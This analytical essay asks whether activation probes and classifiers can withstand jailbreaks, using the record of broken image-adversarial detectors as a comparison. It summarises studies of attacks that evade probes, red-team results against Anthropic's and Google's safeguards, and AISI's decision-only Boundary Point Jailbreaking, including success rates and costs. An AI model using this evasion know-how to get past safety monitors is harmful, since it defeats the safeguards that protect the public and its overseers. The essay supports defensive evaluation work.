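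Real layers have thousands of activations, and Bailey and colleagues conclude from their experiments that these activations are "highly malleable", meaning that many different patterns can produce the same behaviour. Li and Li had abandoned their first detector for a similar reason. It relied on directions that hardly affected the label.

The parallel with images is weaker than Rando and colleagues suggest. Attackers could learn to avoid the signs of tampering that the image detectors looked for, but they cannot simply leave out the harmful content that a jailbreak probe looks for.

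In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) also draw on the image record. They write that attackers can fool a language model and its detector together, as they did with images. But the detectors in that comparison were separate text classifiers that did not use the model's activations. They were meant to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model processes for someone else.

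A jailbreaker has more freedom over the input than someone attacking an image classifier but needs much more from the output, so jailbreaks are not necessarily harder to stop. The image attacker only has to raise one wrong logit above the others, while a jailbreaker may need hundreds of correct, coherent words. Bailey and colleagues accept that this difference could matter, and report that on one complex task the model did worse when its activations had to look harmless.

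### Misuse is a different problem

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, argue that white-box attackers, the usual opponents in image research, matter little for jailbreaks. If a company keeps its model's weights secret, its customers can't compute the gradients that white-box attacks use. If the weights are public, an attacker can retrain the model to stop refusing and so doesn't need a jailbreak. They therefore call white-box robustness "only an aspirational goal" and prefer to test defences against attackers who can't see the weights or key parts of the defence.

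*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, supports matching the test to the purpose. It contrasts a spam filter whose attackers cannot reach the model with a self-driving car, which designers may want to test against the worst case. A probe on a hosted chatbot is like the spam filter in how little access attackers have. But one leaked answer about a weapon could do far more damage than one spam email, which is a reason to consider the worst case too.

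Keeping weights secret has also been a poor defence. Jain and colleagues note that attackers evaded image detectors even without the detectors' weights, and that jailbreaks built on open models often work on commercial ones.

Jain and colleagues also estimated that automated attacks on language models took 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images. An attacker can change a pixel slightly in the direction of the gradient, but can only replace a word with another word. They proposed limiting the attacker's computation in tests, as image researchers limit distortion, and considered a defence valuable if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs.

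Jain and colleagues themselves call the discreteness of text "only a temporary roadblock" for attackers. Nasr and colleagues add that a defence is not secure in the way a good cipher is if someone can break it in a day on a cluster of ordinary hardware. Jailbreaks written by hand often work better than automated ones, so the computation that automated search requires protects a model only from attackers who rely on that search.

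A more ambitious argument is that designers need to cover the set of harmful outputs an attacker might want, instead of every possible input. Zou and colleagues call circuit breakers "attack-agnostic" because the defence disrupts the states behind harmful answers whatever prompt led to them. They also point out that a model writes its answer in many steps, and that the attacker has to keep control at every one.

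Checking every token would be a large advantage if an attack's chances of evading the defence were independent across tokens. With a 99% chance at each token, an attack would then get a 500-token answer through only 0.7% of the time. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a prompt that shifts the activations in a direction that evades the defence at one token may do so at all of them. The LID detector checked every layer of an image classifier, and a single high-confidence attack evaded it.

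Covering a whole set of harmful outputs is also difficult, because the same knowledge can be expressed in many ways and an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions. Rando and colleagues make these points in reply to the argument that jailbreaks may be easier to stop than adversarial images. On that argument, an image classifier must recognise guacamole when it is there and never report it in a picture of a cat, while a language model must only avoid explaining how to build explosives. If a request is split and each answer really is harmless on its own, there may be nothing in the activations for a probe to find, a problem the image detectors did not face.

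Companies that deploy probes differ in how much they claim for them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post announcing its system, claims that attackers can trick a model's output but find it "much harder to manipulate its internal representations". The post includes no measurement of this.

Cunningham and colleagues, in the paper behind the post, support a narrower claim. On recorded jailbreak attempts, their probe and a language-model classifier agreed less about which attempts were most suspicious than two language-model classifiers did with each other. An attacker would therefore have to fool two systems that tend to make different mistakes. But the people who made those attempts were not trying to evade this probe, and Nasr and colleagues report that combining several detectors did not stop their attacks.

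Anthropic also argues that jailbreaks make the model less useful. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of a set of hard science questions correctly without a jailbreak, and 32% and 49% with two different jailbreaks. These jailbreaks disguised text to get it past classifiers that take only text as input, so the drop is weak evidence of how much evading a probe would degrade the model. Because of the gap between the two results, Anthropic expected attackers to find methods that degrade the model less.

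Kramár and colleagues at Google are less optimistic. Citing Nasr and colleagues, they write that greatly reducing the success of adaptive attacks may be "extremely challenging, if not impossible". They present their work as a supplement to measures aimed at users, such as monitoring accounts for misuse. Jain and colleagues likewise suggest that a filter too crude to block prompts could still help a company identify malicious users.

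The biggest difference between misuse and the image setting is that a hosted system can observe an attacker's repeated attempts, whereas an image attacker with the weights could work unseen for as long as necessary. Suppose a hosted system flags half of an attacker's attempts and 0.05% of ordinary messages, the false-positive rate Cunningham and colleagues report for their final system. An attacker who needs 100 attempts gets about 50 flags, while an ordinary user who sends 1,000 messages usually gets one or none. Most individual flags may still be false alarms, because attacks are rare, but an account with 50 flags stands out.

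Some users trigger more false alarms than others. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built is prone to flagging harmless scientific requests, so a chemist could collect many flags while doing ordinary work. Attackers can also spread their attempts over many accounts, or practise on an open model first. After a successful jailbreak, a company can ban the account and update its defence, but the attacker still has the answer.

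### The record is mainly about testing

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences without new techniques, and concluded that the issue with evaluations was "methodological rather than technical". Their attacks were consistently simpler than those the designers had used. Many designers had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, but had not worked out how to adapt it.

They also say they are not claiming that the underlying ideas lack merit, and that proper testing might show that some versions improve robustness. If the problem lies in testing, the image record is a reason to distrust the published numbers for jailbreak defences, but it does not show how well these defences would do in a proper test.

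But the phrase "methodological rather than technical" describes the evaluations, not the defences. In a footnote, Tramèr and colleagues say that most of the thirteen defences did not improve robustness even partially. Better tests would have prevented false claims, but they would not have made those defences work. Of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined in 2018, only the two forms of adversarial training performed as their designers had claimed. Success this rare is some reason to expect failure, though it does not prove that failure is inevitable.

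All thirteen defences were also claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. Companies that deploy probes on hosted models mostly make a weaker claim, that the probes stop many of the attackers they face. The image record contains few tests of that weaker claim.

Nasr and colleagues argue that the testing of language-model defences is "strictly worse" than the testing of image defences was a decade ago. Designers often test against a fixed list of old jailbreaks, or run a standard automated attack without adapting it to the defence. Image researchers could at least rely on PGD, which took little compute and usually worked when the gradients were sound. Nasr and colleagues say gradient attacks on language models are still unreliable, and recommend using human attackers as well.

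*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) included tests where an adversarial input was guaranteed to exist, and the best text attacks of the time did not find it. Jain and colleagues saw the weakness of text attacks as a possible advantage for defenders, but it also means that a defence can look strong because nobody has searched well enough, as happened with defences that masked their gradients.

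Measuring success is also harder for jailbreaks. A tester can check an attack on an image classifier by comparing two labels, but someone has to decide whether the answer to a jailbreak is harmful, and researchers usually give this job to another language model. Rando and colleagues point out that some of these judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless, which makes a defence look worse than it is. Conversely, a defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge will block the answers the judge would have marked as harmful, and so get a nearly perfect score even if both miss other harmful answers. The published figures for jailbreak defences may therefore be wrong in either direction, although reused attacks will tend to make a defence look better than it is.

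### Where the views part

Whether the precedent of the image detectors applies depends on whether a model has to be in a detectable internal state to give harmful help. If all the states that produce such help share a feature that a probe can read, Zou and colleagues are right, and even an attacker with the weights cannot evade the probe. If many unrelated states produce it, the defender has to anticipate them all, and the precedent applies. A middle possibility is that an attacker can make the activations look harmless but gets worse answers. How much this helps the defender depends on what the attacker wants. A small loss of quality hardly matters in an insulting poem, but it could ruin a long technical procedure.

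Views differ on how much protection secrecy and limited access give. Those who stress the differences between misuse and image attacks expect a probe to still provide most of its protection against customers who can only send prompts. Those who stress the image precedent expect attackers to get around secrecy by practising on open models. Settling this requires testing the same defence against attackers with different levels of access, which secrecy makes harder for outsiders. Rando and colleagues warn that companies update their models without announcing it, so a researcher often cannot repeat an earlier result or tell which version an attack broke.

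The views also differ on whether training a detector on attacks makes it robust. Bailey and colleagues give a way to test this by repeatedly retraining the detector on successful attacks. If only a few kinds of activation can evade it, retraining should soon cover them all, but if there are very many, the attacker will keep finding new ones.

Nasr and colleagues expect training on a fixed set of attacks to fail, because in image research only training against attacks optimised during training gave meaningful robustness. They count circuit breakers among the defences trained on known attacks. This classification fits poorly, because Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on harmful answers and no attacks. The failure of early adversarial training is therefore weaker evidence about circuit breakers.

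Jain and colleagues count the large amount of computation needed to attack text in the defender's favour, but it also makes adversarial training harder. Adversarial training on images is practical because a few gradient computations are enough to produce an attack. The text attack that Jain and colleagues studied took 513,000 model evaluations, and a defender might need thousands of such attacks for training. Some defenders avoid the search over words by directly changing the model's activations during training. This takes much less computation, but it protects the model only if those changes resemble the ones that real prompts can cause.

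## Can a model give harmful help while its activations look harmless?

Feature matching evaded image detectors by copying the activations of a legitimate image, but it would not help a jailbreaker. A model computes its output from its activations, so if a request for help with a weapon produced exactly the same activations as a request for a cake recipe, the model would write a cake recipe.

The model computes its answer from its activations, so they must carry the harmful task in some form. Researchers disagree about whether prompts can produce a form that a probe does not recognise, and about how good the answer still is when they do.

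### Tampering, intent and content

How easily an attacker can evade a detector depends on what the detector checks for. Most image detectors checked for signs of tampering, which attackers could learn to remove because the network could still mislabel an image without them. Jailbreak detectors can instead check for the user's intent or for harmful content.

A detector can pick up a user's intent, meaning what they plan to do with the answer, only as far as the conversation reveals it, and a jailbreaker chooses what to write. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A thief could type the same sentence, and the model would compute the same activations, so no probe could tell the two users apart.

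The content of the answer offers the best case for detection, because the model has to work out the harmful instructions in order to write them, however an attacker disguises the request.

Bailey and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3 8B using harmless and harmful text with no jailbreaks in it, then tested them on a range of existing jailbreaks. Probes that read the answer worked better than probes that read only the prompt, and the better probes usually caught 90% or more of the jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%. So the ordinary jailbreaks of 2024 left the usual signs of harmful content in place, but their designers had not been trying to remove them.

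### What it cost to evade the probes

Bailey and colleagues' attacks often cut the share of harmful cases that a probe caught from 100% to 0%, while about 90% of the jailbreaks still worked. On a harder task, writing SQL queries, evading the probes made the model's code wrong more often.

The second result matters because the first could hardly have shown a loss of quality, since an automated grader judged the harmful answers and the model already scored close to the maximum. SQL allows a stricter test, because each query can be run on a database and its output checked. The model was Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and the probes were meant to detect when it was writing SQL. Under attack, it still wrote SQL almost every time without being detected, but fewer of the queries were correct when the attack had to evade probes on more layers. This happened with all four kinds of probe, and most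 clearly with those built on sparse features.

The probes may have relied on some of the same features the model needs to write good SQL, in which case hiding those features would always make the code worse. But evading probes at 26 layers at once is also a harder search than evading a probe at one, and a poor search may disturb the model more than necessary. Bailey and colleagues leave open whether a better attack would avoid the drop in SQL quality. The model is also very small, and a larger one might have more ways of doing the same task.

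They also tried to keep the model's answers to ordinary chat messages the same while making its activations point in a completely different direction. The output was mostly incoherent by the time the cosine similarity between the altered and original activations had fallen to about 0.3, the level for two unrelated messages. This rules out arbitrary changes to the activations, but an attacker rarely needs such large changes. Evading a linear probe only requires moving the activations across one flat boundary.

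The same paper includes a test on images, where the attacker did not face this trade-off because the attack needed no useful output from the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had observed in 2024 that attacks which change a classifier's label leave its earlier layers largely unaffected. Probes on those layers can still identify the true class, so they proposed combining the probes' predictions as a defence. Bailey and colleagues trained 52 such probes on a CIFAR-10 classifier and changed 100 images by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. When the attack targeted the probes as well as the final label, the accuracy of most of the probes fell to zero.

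### A detector that survived its designers' attacks

In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues published the most direct comparison of activation-based detectors under attack. They tested their own detector, manifold trajectory kinetics (MTK), which follows a prompt's nearest neighbours from layer to layer. They also tested four rivals: HiddenDetect, which measures closeness to refusal; SaP, which learns a safe region; HSF, a small classifier that reads the last layer; and GradSafe, which uses gradients instead of activations.

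Each detector was tested against an attack designed to defeat it by someone with full access to the model and the detector. The thresholds were set to flag about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, and the actual rates ranged from 3% to 9%.

| Detector | Llama 2 7B: jailbreaks that worked | Llama 2 7B: attacks caught | Vicuna 7B: jailbreaks that worked | Vicuna 7B: attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
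| HiddenDetect | 81% | 4% | 90% | 0% |
| SaP | 62% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| HSF | 67% | 28% | 90% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 57% | 12% | 81% | 0% |
| MTK | 72% | 76% | 88% | 85% |

The four rival detectors failed almost completely, as most of the image detectors had. On Vicuna they caught none of the jailbreaks, at least 81% of which worked. So these two small models from 2023 could give harmful help while their activations looked harmless to these detectors, at least if any harmful answer counts as help. The tests measured only whether the jailbreak worked, not how good the answer was.

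MTK did much better, but its result cannot be compared directly with the other detectors' results. Its detection score depends on how neighbours rank, which changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Attacks on MTK therefore had to target smooth substitutes for its score, while attacks on the rival detectors could target their actual scores. The intrinsic-dimensionality detector for images also survived attacks that could not follow its score properly, then failed against a simpler one. All the figures come from MTK's designers, who acknowledge that a stronger attack might keep a jailbreak's activations among those of harmless prompts throughout the network.

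Zhang and colleagues summarise each test by the share of attempts that both jailbreak the model and escape detection, which they calculate by multiplying the success rate by the share that the detector missed. For MTK on Llama 2 this is $0.72\times(1-0.76)$, or 17%. The multiplication is correct only if successful attempts are as likely to be caught as failed ones, and whether they are is the question in dispute. If producing harmful help tends to leave traces in the activations, successful attempts are caught more often and the true figure is lower, possibly zero. If the attempts that escape detection are mostly successful ones, it could be as high as 24%.

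Some of their other results hint at such a relationship. They varied how strongly one of the attacks on MTK favoured evasion over jailbreaking. When it favoured jailbreaking most, the detector caught 80% of attempts and 62% of the jailbreaks worked. When it favoured evasion most, the detector caught 29% and 21% worked. Looking harmless may make jailbreaks less effective, or the search may simply have been unable to do both things well.

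MTK also does much worse at the low false positive rates that a busy chatbot needs. On an attack not designed to evade it, MTK caught 93% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 5%, 74% at 1%, and 19% at 0.1%.

### How much capability a jailbreak costs

Researchers have also measured how much worse a model's answers become when someone jailbreaks it, whether or not a probe is involved. It is hard to grade instructions for a weapon, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used questions with known answers and made models refuse them. They told or trained the models to refuse biology or maths, or reworded school maths problems to be about bombs and drug smuggling. Then they jailbroke the models and computed

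$$\text{jailbreak tax}=\frac{A_{\text{base}}-A_{\text{jail}}}{A_{\text{base}}}$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy of the model without the added refusals, and $A_{\text{jail}}$ is the accuracy of the jailbroken model on the questions it answers. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the tax is 25%.

The jailbreak tax, the loss of accuracy in a jailbroken model's answers, depended mostly on the attack. Some of the eight attacks caused almost no loss, while one in which another language model rewrites the request reduced accuracy by up to 92% on school maths. In one case, a jailbroken model explained its reasoning at length and answered 7 kilograms where the correct answer was 20. Attacks that got past refusals equally often could have very different taxes, so a high success rate does not mean the answers are useful. Nikolić and colleagues found that the tax was no lower for larger versions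 of Llama 3.1 or for easier maths problems.

A newer Anthropic study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that the tax does shrink as models improve. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and asked them harmless multiple-choice questions about biology and other sciences. They tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best, as a determined attacker would. The table gives accuracy without a jailbreak and average accuracy with one, for the weakest model and for the strongest at its highest reasoning setting.

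| Test | Haiku 4.5, no jailbreak | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, no jailbreak | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 65% | 39% | 92% | 87% |
| Biosecurity knowledge (WMDP) | 82% | 55% | 90% | 88% |
| Virology laboratory skills (VCT) | 48% | 33% | 72% | 67% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | 38% | 67% | 67% |
| DNA cloning problems (CloningScenarios) | 58% | 40% | 97% | 73% |

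Haiku lost a third of its accuracy on average and Opus 7.7%, most of it on the cloning problems, which are long and need many steps. Accuracy generally fell more on tasks that need more reasoning, but this pattern rests on only five tests. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals used tools to carry out open-ended biology tasks, and nine jailbreaks cut its score by 40% on average.

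The two studies may disagree about larger models because they used different attacks. None of the 28 jailbreaks in Zhu and colleagues needs another language model to rewrite the question, the kind of attack that reduced accuracy most in the earlier study. Most of them disguise the text with a cipher, and a model's accuracy closely tracked how well it deciphered the text. Better models read ciphers more easily, so they lose less accuracy.

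The jailbreak tax is also limited as evidence about probes. It measures how much performance a model loses when it has to handle a disguised request, whereas a jailbreaker who wants to evade a probe has to change how the model represents the task. A model that reads ciphers fluently can lose nothing to the disguise and still perform worse when its representation of the task is changed.

The nearest evidence on evasion comes from Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack published in 2026. Zhu and colleagues ran it against the classifier that Anthropic uses to block dangerous biology exchanges. On three models, between 92% and 100% of attempts got past the classifier, and accuracy fell by less than 5%. Among 135 versions of the attack compared on one model, those that fooled the classifier more thoroughly did not reduce accuracy more. At least for this safeguard, that contradicts the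 hope that evading a better safeguard must make the answers worse. But Zhu and colleagues do not describe the classifier as reading activations, so a probe might be harder to evade without losing accuracy.

The study also measured evasion and accuracy on different prompts, using 25 harmful requests for evasion and harmless questions for accuracy. It counted a request as evading the classifier whenever the classifier did not block it, so a refusal would presumably count as evasion too. The study therefore does not show directly that any single answer was harmful, correct and unflagged.

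### An experiment that would settle the question

Zhu and colleagues plotted how often each jailbreak evaded the classifier against how much it lowered accuracy. The same plot for a probe would come close to settling the dispute if the experimenters measured evasion and accuracy on the same answers.

They would need difficult tasks that the model refuses to do and whose answers can be checked, which the method of Nikolić and colleagues can supply. The probe should read the answer as the model writes it, at many layers, with a threshold that flags perhaps 0.1% of harmless exchanges. The test should include harmless exchanges on the same subjects, so that the probe can't succeed by recognising the topic.

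The experimenters would then run each task with the refusals removed, with a jailbreak that ignores the probe, and with one designed to evade it. Suppose the model gets 80% of the tasks right without refusals and 76% with the ordinary jailbreak, but only 40% of its answers are both right and unflagged when the attacker tries to evade the probe. Jailbreaking then lowers the score by 4 points, and evading the probe lowers it by another 36. Without the 76% figure, the experimenters could mistakenly attribute the full 40-point drop to the probe.

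The most important evidence will be how the 36-point gap changes as attackers put in more effort and models become more capable. If it closes, models can give harmful help without the features that the probe reads, and the image detectors are a good precedent. If it stays wide, that would suggest that models need those features, but this conclusion would always be less firm because one successful attack could refute it. People other than the probe's designers should look for that attack.

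A probe that catches forbidden maths may behave differently from one that catches real harm. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to versions of their models that don't refuse requests, to run such tests on harmful tasks with checkable results, such as those in cybersecurity.

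## How much depends on what the attacker can see

Most of the attacks that broke the image detectors used the detector's weights. A hosted chatbot runs on the company's servers, so its customers have neither the weights nor the activations, and usually learn only whether the system answered. But when Carlini and Wagner tested image detectors against attackers without the weights in 2017, secrecy helped very little. The image record therefore still matters to companies that keep their probes secret.

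### Image attackers without the weights

To simulate their limited-knowledge attacker, who lacks the detector's weights, Carlini and Wagner split the training images in half and trained one copy of the defence on each half. With full access to the first copy, they made adversarial images and tested them on the second, which stood in for the defender's copy.

They began with Grosse's detector, which adds a class for adversarial images to the classifier. In a baseline test on two networks with no defence, adversarial images transferred from one to the other 98% of the time, with an average L2 distortion of 5.1. With the detector in place, the transfer rate was still 98%, and the average distortion rose 4%, to 5.3. Gong's detector, a separate network, gave the same result.

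With full access, the attack had needed a distortion of only 2.05 on an undefended network and 2.26 against Grosse's detector. Without the weights, it needed nearly two and a half times as much in both cases. Spread evenly over an MNIST digit, a distortion of 5.3 changes each pixel by about 48 on the 0-to-255 scale, which people would notice. Keeping the weights secret therefore gave some protection on MNIST, but it protected the undefended classifier almost as well as the one with the detector.

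Against Metzen's side network, the attacker had access to the classifier but not the detector. Low-confidence adversarial images made to evade one detector also evaded a second one 84% of the time. High-confidence images did so 98% of the time and needed 28% more distortion, which was still too little to see. Carlini and Wagner report these figures for MNIST, but Metzen and colleagues built the detector for CIFAR-10, so Carlini and Wagner may have named the wrong dataset.

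In the test of Feinman's density estimate, the defender kept 95% of the training data and the attacker got the other 5%. The attacker estimated the density from that 5%, and the attack worked with no extra distortion. The estimate depends only on where each class's images lie in the last hidden layer, which can be worked out almost as well from a small sample as from the full set.

On CIFAR-10, Feinman's dropout detector had forced an attacker with full access to add more distortion than any other detector did. On MNIST, images made on one network fooled a network trained on different data 90% of the time. Increasing the distortion by 15%, to an average of 4.23, raised that rate to 98%.

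Dropout was hard to beat because it takes away most of the advantage of having the weights. With a fixed network, an attacker can exploit a weakness that only this network has. With dropout, an image that relies on such a weakness fools the network on some runs and not others, and the detector uses that disagreement to flag the image. The attacker has to find weaknesses shared by nearly all the networks that dropout produces, and networks trained on other data tend to share them too. On CIFAR-10, an image that transfers between networks needs about four times the distortion of one that does not, which accounts for most of the fivefold increase in distortion that dropout caused.

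But dropout did little to stop attackers who did not have the weights. The 4.23 is below the 5.1 needed for transfer between undefended networks, although the two attacks differed.

The 2017 image attacker could train a network of the same design on similar data, and sometimes had the real classifier. A customer of a closed chatbot cannot compute the activations that the probe reads, but can send thousands of messages and learn from the replies, whereas the image attacker tried each image on the real system once.

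### Anthropic's probe and the people paid to break it

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a deployed probe. Its first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, were separate language models that read the prompt and the answer. They refused 0.38% of real traffic and increased computation by 23%. In the newer system, a probe reads all of Claude's layers as Claude writes, and passes suspicious exchanges to a language-model classifier.

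Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month starting December 1, 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and 0.05% of all traffic met the combined score's threshold for refusal. That figure includes both correct and mistaken refusals, so the false positive rate is at most 0.05%.

Red-teamers, people paid to attack the system and report what works, tested it through its programming interface. They tried to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The largest reward was $35,000. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as the answer from a model without safeguards.

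| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Cost relative to the first system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
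| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The probe clearly reduced the compute the system needed, but the system refused more often than the two before it. The often-quoted drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% uses the figure published in 2025 as its baseline, though Anthropic's later version of the separate classifiers already refused only 0.073%.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the probe-based system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no method that got the system to answer all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues call this system the most robust of the four, but one discovery is too few to rank them. If every attempt had the same small chance of success and the probe-based system were as easy to break as the one before it, red-teamers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000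 attempts, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even if the system were as weak as the oldest one, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed four of the eight questions and the rewards after testing the first two systems.

The results also depended on who did the testing. Bounty hunters found no method that got the system with two language-model classifiers to answer all the questions, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention this in a footnote. They report no comparable attempt on the system with the probe, and no attack by anyone who had the model's weights, its gradients or the probe's scores. The red-teaming therefore shows that customers with ordinary access found the system hard to break, but not how much of that difficulty came from the probe and how much from its secrecy.

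Anthropic also learned that attackers may not have to evade the detector. During development and red-teaming, bugs in the surrounding software worked as jailbreaks that even a perfect probe would not have stopped.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues report more about errors than Anthropic does, but less about attackers. Their probe for cyberattack requests costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. They chose its threshold by weighting false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The table compares the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the same prompts as harmful or harmless.

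| Test prompts | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts wrongly flagged** | | |
| Ordinary short coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary prompts of up to a million tokens | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Harmful prompts missed** | | |
| Short, undisguised requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
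| Requests hidden in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Requests that turn harmful over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests rewritten by another model | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe does well on known jailbreaks and badly on rewritten requests. Kramár and colleagues call the rewritten requests adaptive red-teaming, but each prompt came from a single rewrite, with no separate search for a version that would evade the probe. Two in five got past the probe on the first try, so an attacker might not need many tries. A more elaborate method with repeated feedback did not work significantly better than the single rewrite.

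A different design missed under 4% of the rewritten requests, but flagged 44% of the very long ordinary prompts. No probe was best on every test. The tests cover only prompts, cyberattacks and single-layer probes, so Google's figures do not show whether reading the answer would have caught the requests the probe missed. Nobody used the probe's weights or gradients to build any of the five sets of attacks.

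### Attackers who learn only whether a prompt gets through

Hiding everything except the final decision is not enough to stop a persistent attacker. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which introduced the automated attack that Zhu and colleagues also used. The attacker learned only whether the system blocked each input, yet the attack succeeded against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that screens prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5. Human red-teamers had spent over 3,700 hours on Anthropic's classifiers and found one fully successful attack.

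AISI used about 660,000 queries and $330 to attack Anthropic's system, and about 800,000 queries and $210 to attack OpenAI's. Developing the method took months, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with AISI's help. Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist people with less skill and smaller budgets.

The attack targeted separate models that monitor the conversation, so the result does not prove that it would work on a probe. But a probe that blocks a request gives the attacker the same yes-or-no signal, which is hard for a company to remove. When Anthropic's Fable 5 blocks a request, for example, the user sees a notice and an older model answers instead. Without the notice, honest users would not know why their answers had become worse.

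According to Computer Weekly, AISI has found a way around every system it has tested. Over several generations of models, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (one that works on most questions of a given kind) rose from minutes to several hours. So some defences slow down skilled attackers, an effect the image studies rarely measured.

### Bans, limits and updates

AISI ran its attack on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. On a standard account, AISI says, repeated flags would probably have led to a ban. The $330 is therefore the price of the attack when the attacker can't be banned.

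How much bans would add depends on how quickly a company acts and how easily attackers can open new accounts. Suppose half of an attacker's queries trigger a flag and the company bans an account after 50 flags. Each account would last about 100 queries, so an attack of 660,000 queries would use up 6,600 accounts. With a rate limit of 1,000 messages a day, the same attack from one account would take nearly two years. Neither measure would much hinder an attack that needs only a few dozen attempts, and Kramár and colleagues' figures suggest that some attacks need fewer than that.

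AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because a defence that judges each interaction alone can only be as good as that single judgement. Nine of the ten image detectors in the 2017 study judged each image alone. The tenth, a statistical test by Grosse and colleagues, compares a set of images with a set of natural ones. It failed to detect Carlini and Wagner's attacks on CIFAR-10 even with a set of 10,000 images. But those images were altered versions of different pictures. An attacker who searches by sending queries may send thousands of nearly identical versions of one picture, which should be easier to notice.

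Bans work only if a company can recognise people who come back, and a recent episode suggests that companies may know little about their customers. On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to block foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

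The same episode shows how quickly a company can update a defence. After the government acted over a reported jailbreak, Anthropic trained a new classifier, and Fable 5 was available again on July 1, less than three weeks after the suspension. The Decoder reported that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during everyday coding. The 99% applies to the technique Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic said that making any model fully robust is "probably impossible".

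In the image studies, the designers published a detector, the attackers broke it, and the designers had no chance to respond. A company that hosts a model can update its defences, so a successful attack lasts only until the company notices and repairs the weakness. This helps most against misuse that takes many sessions, such as developing malware over several weeks.

A company can also make its classifier more cautious. In a 2026 post about Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway, and says it made this margin wider than for earlier models. Anthropic describes classifiers as one layer of defence alongside access controls, safety training and monitoring after the fact. It doesn't say in the post whether Fable 5's classifiers read activations.

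### When users hold the weights

None of these measures helps once a developer publishes the model's weights. A linear probe on one layer of Llama 2 7B consists of 4,096 weights and a constant, stored separately from the model, and the model computes the same answer with or without it. A user who runs the model at home can leave the probe out without any company noticing.

Defences built into the weights, such as circuit breakers, are harder to discard. But Jain and colleagues point out that the user can retrain the model, and Schwinn's attack on circuit breakers needed only access to the model's internals.

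A company can still run a private probe on a public model that it hosts. Its attackers then have the model but not the probe, just as Carlini and Wagner's attacker had the real classifier but not Metzen's detector. The image result of 84% to 98% transfers most directly to this case, although a probe that detects harmful content may be harder to fool than one that detects tampering. Attackers with suitable hardware have little reason to evade the probe because they can run the model without it, so it mainly stops people who cannot run a large model themselves.

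With closed models, companies decide which safeguards each user faces. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos's safety depends more on who its users are, and a probe that runs only on Fable would give no protection against someone who steals a Mythos account.

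### What public evidence would settle the question

Outsiders have trouble judging how hard models are to break. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a red-teamer who has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic notes that breaking models looks very easy on social media and perhaps very hard in company papers.

The Fable 5 dispute shows how little agreement there is on what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic called the reported technique narrow and said that other public models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak. Willison (2026) quotes the security expert Katie Moussouris, who read the report at Anthropic's request and said that the model had worked as intended and helped with ordinary defensive work. The government thought the technique serious enough to restrict the model. In a separate case that Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek, a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards.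 Anthropic, which was judging a claim about its own product, examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only publicly available information.

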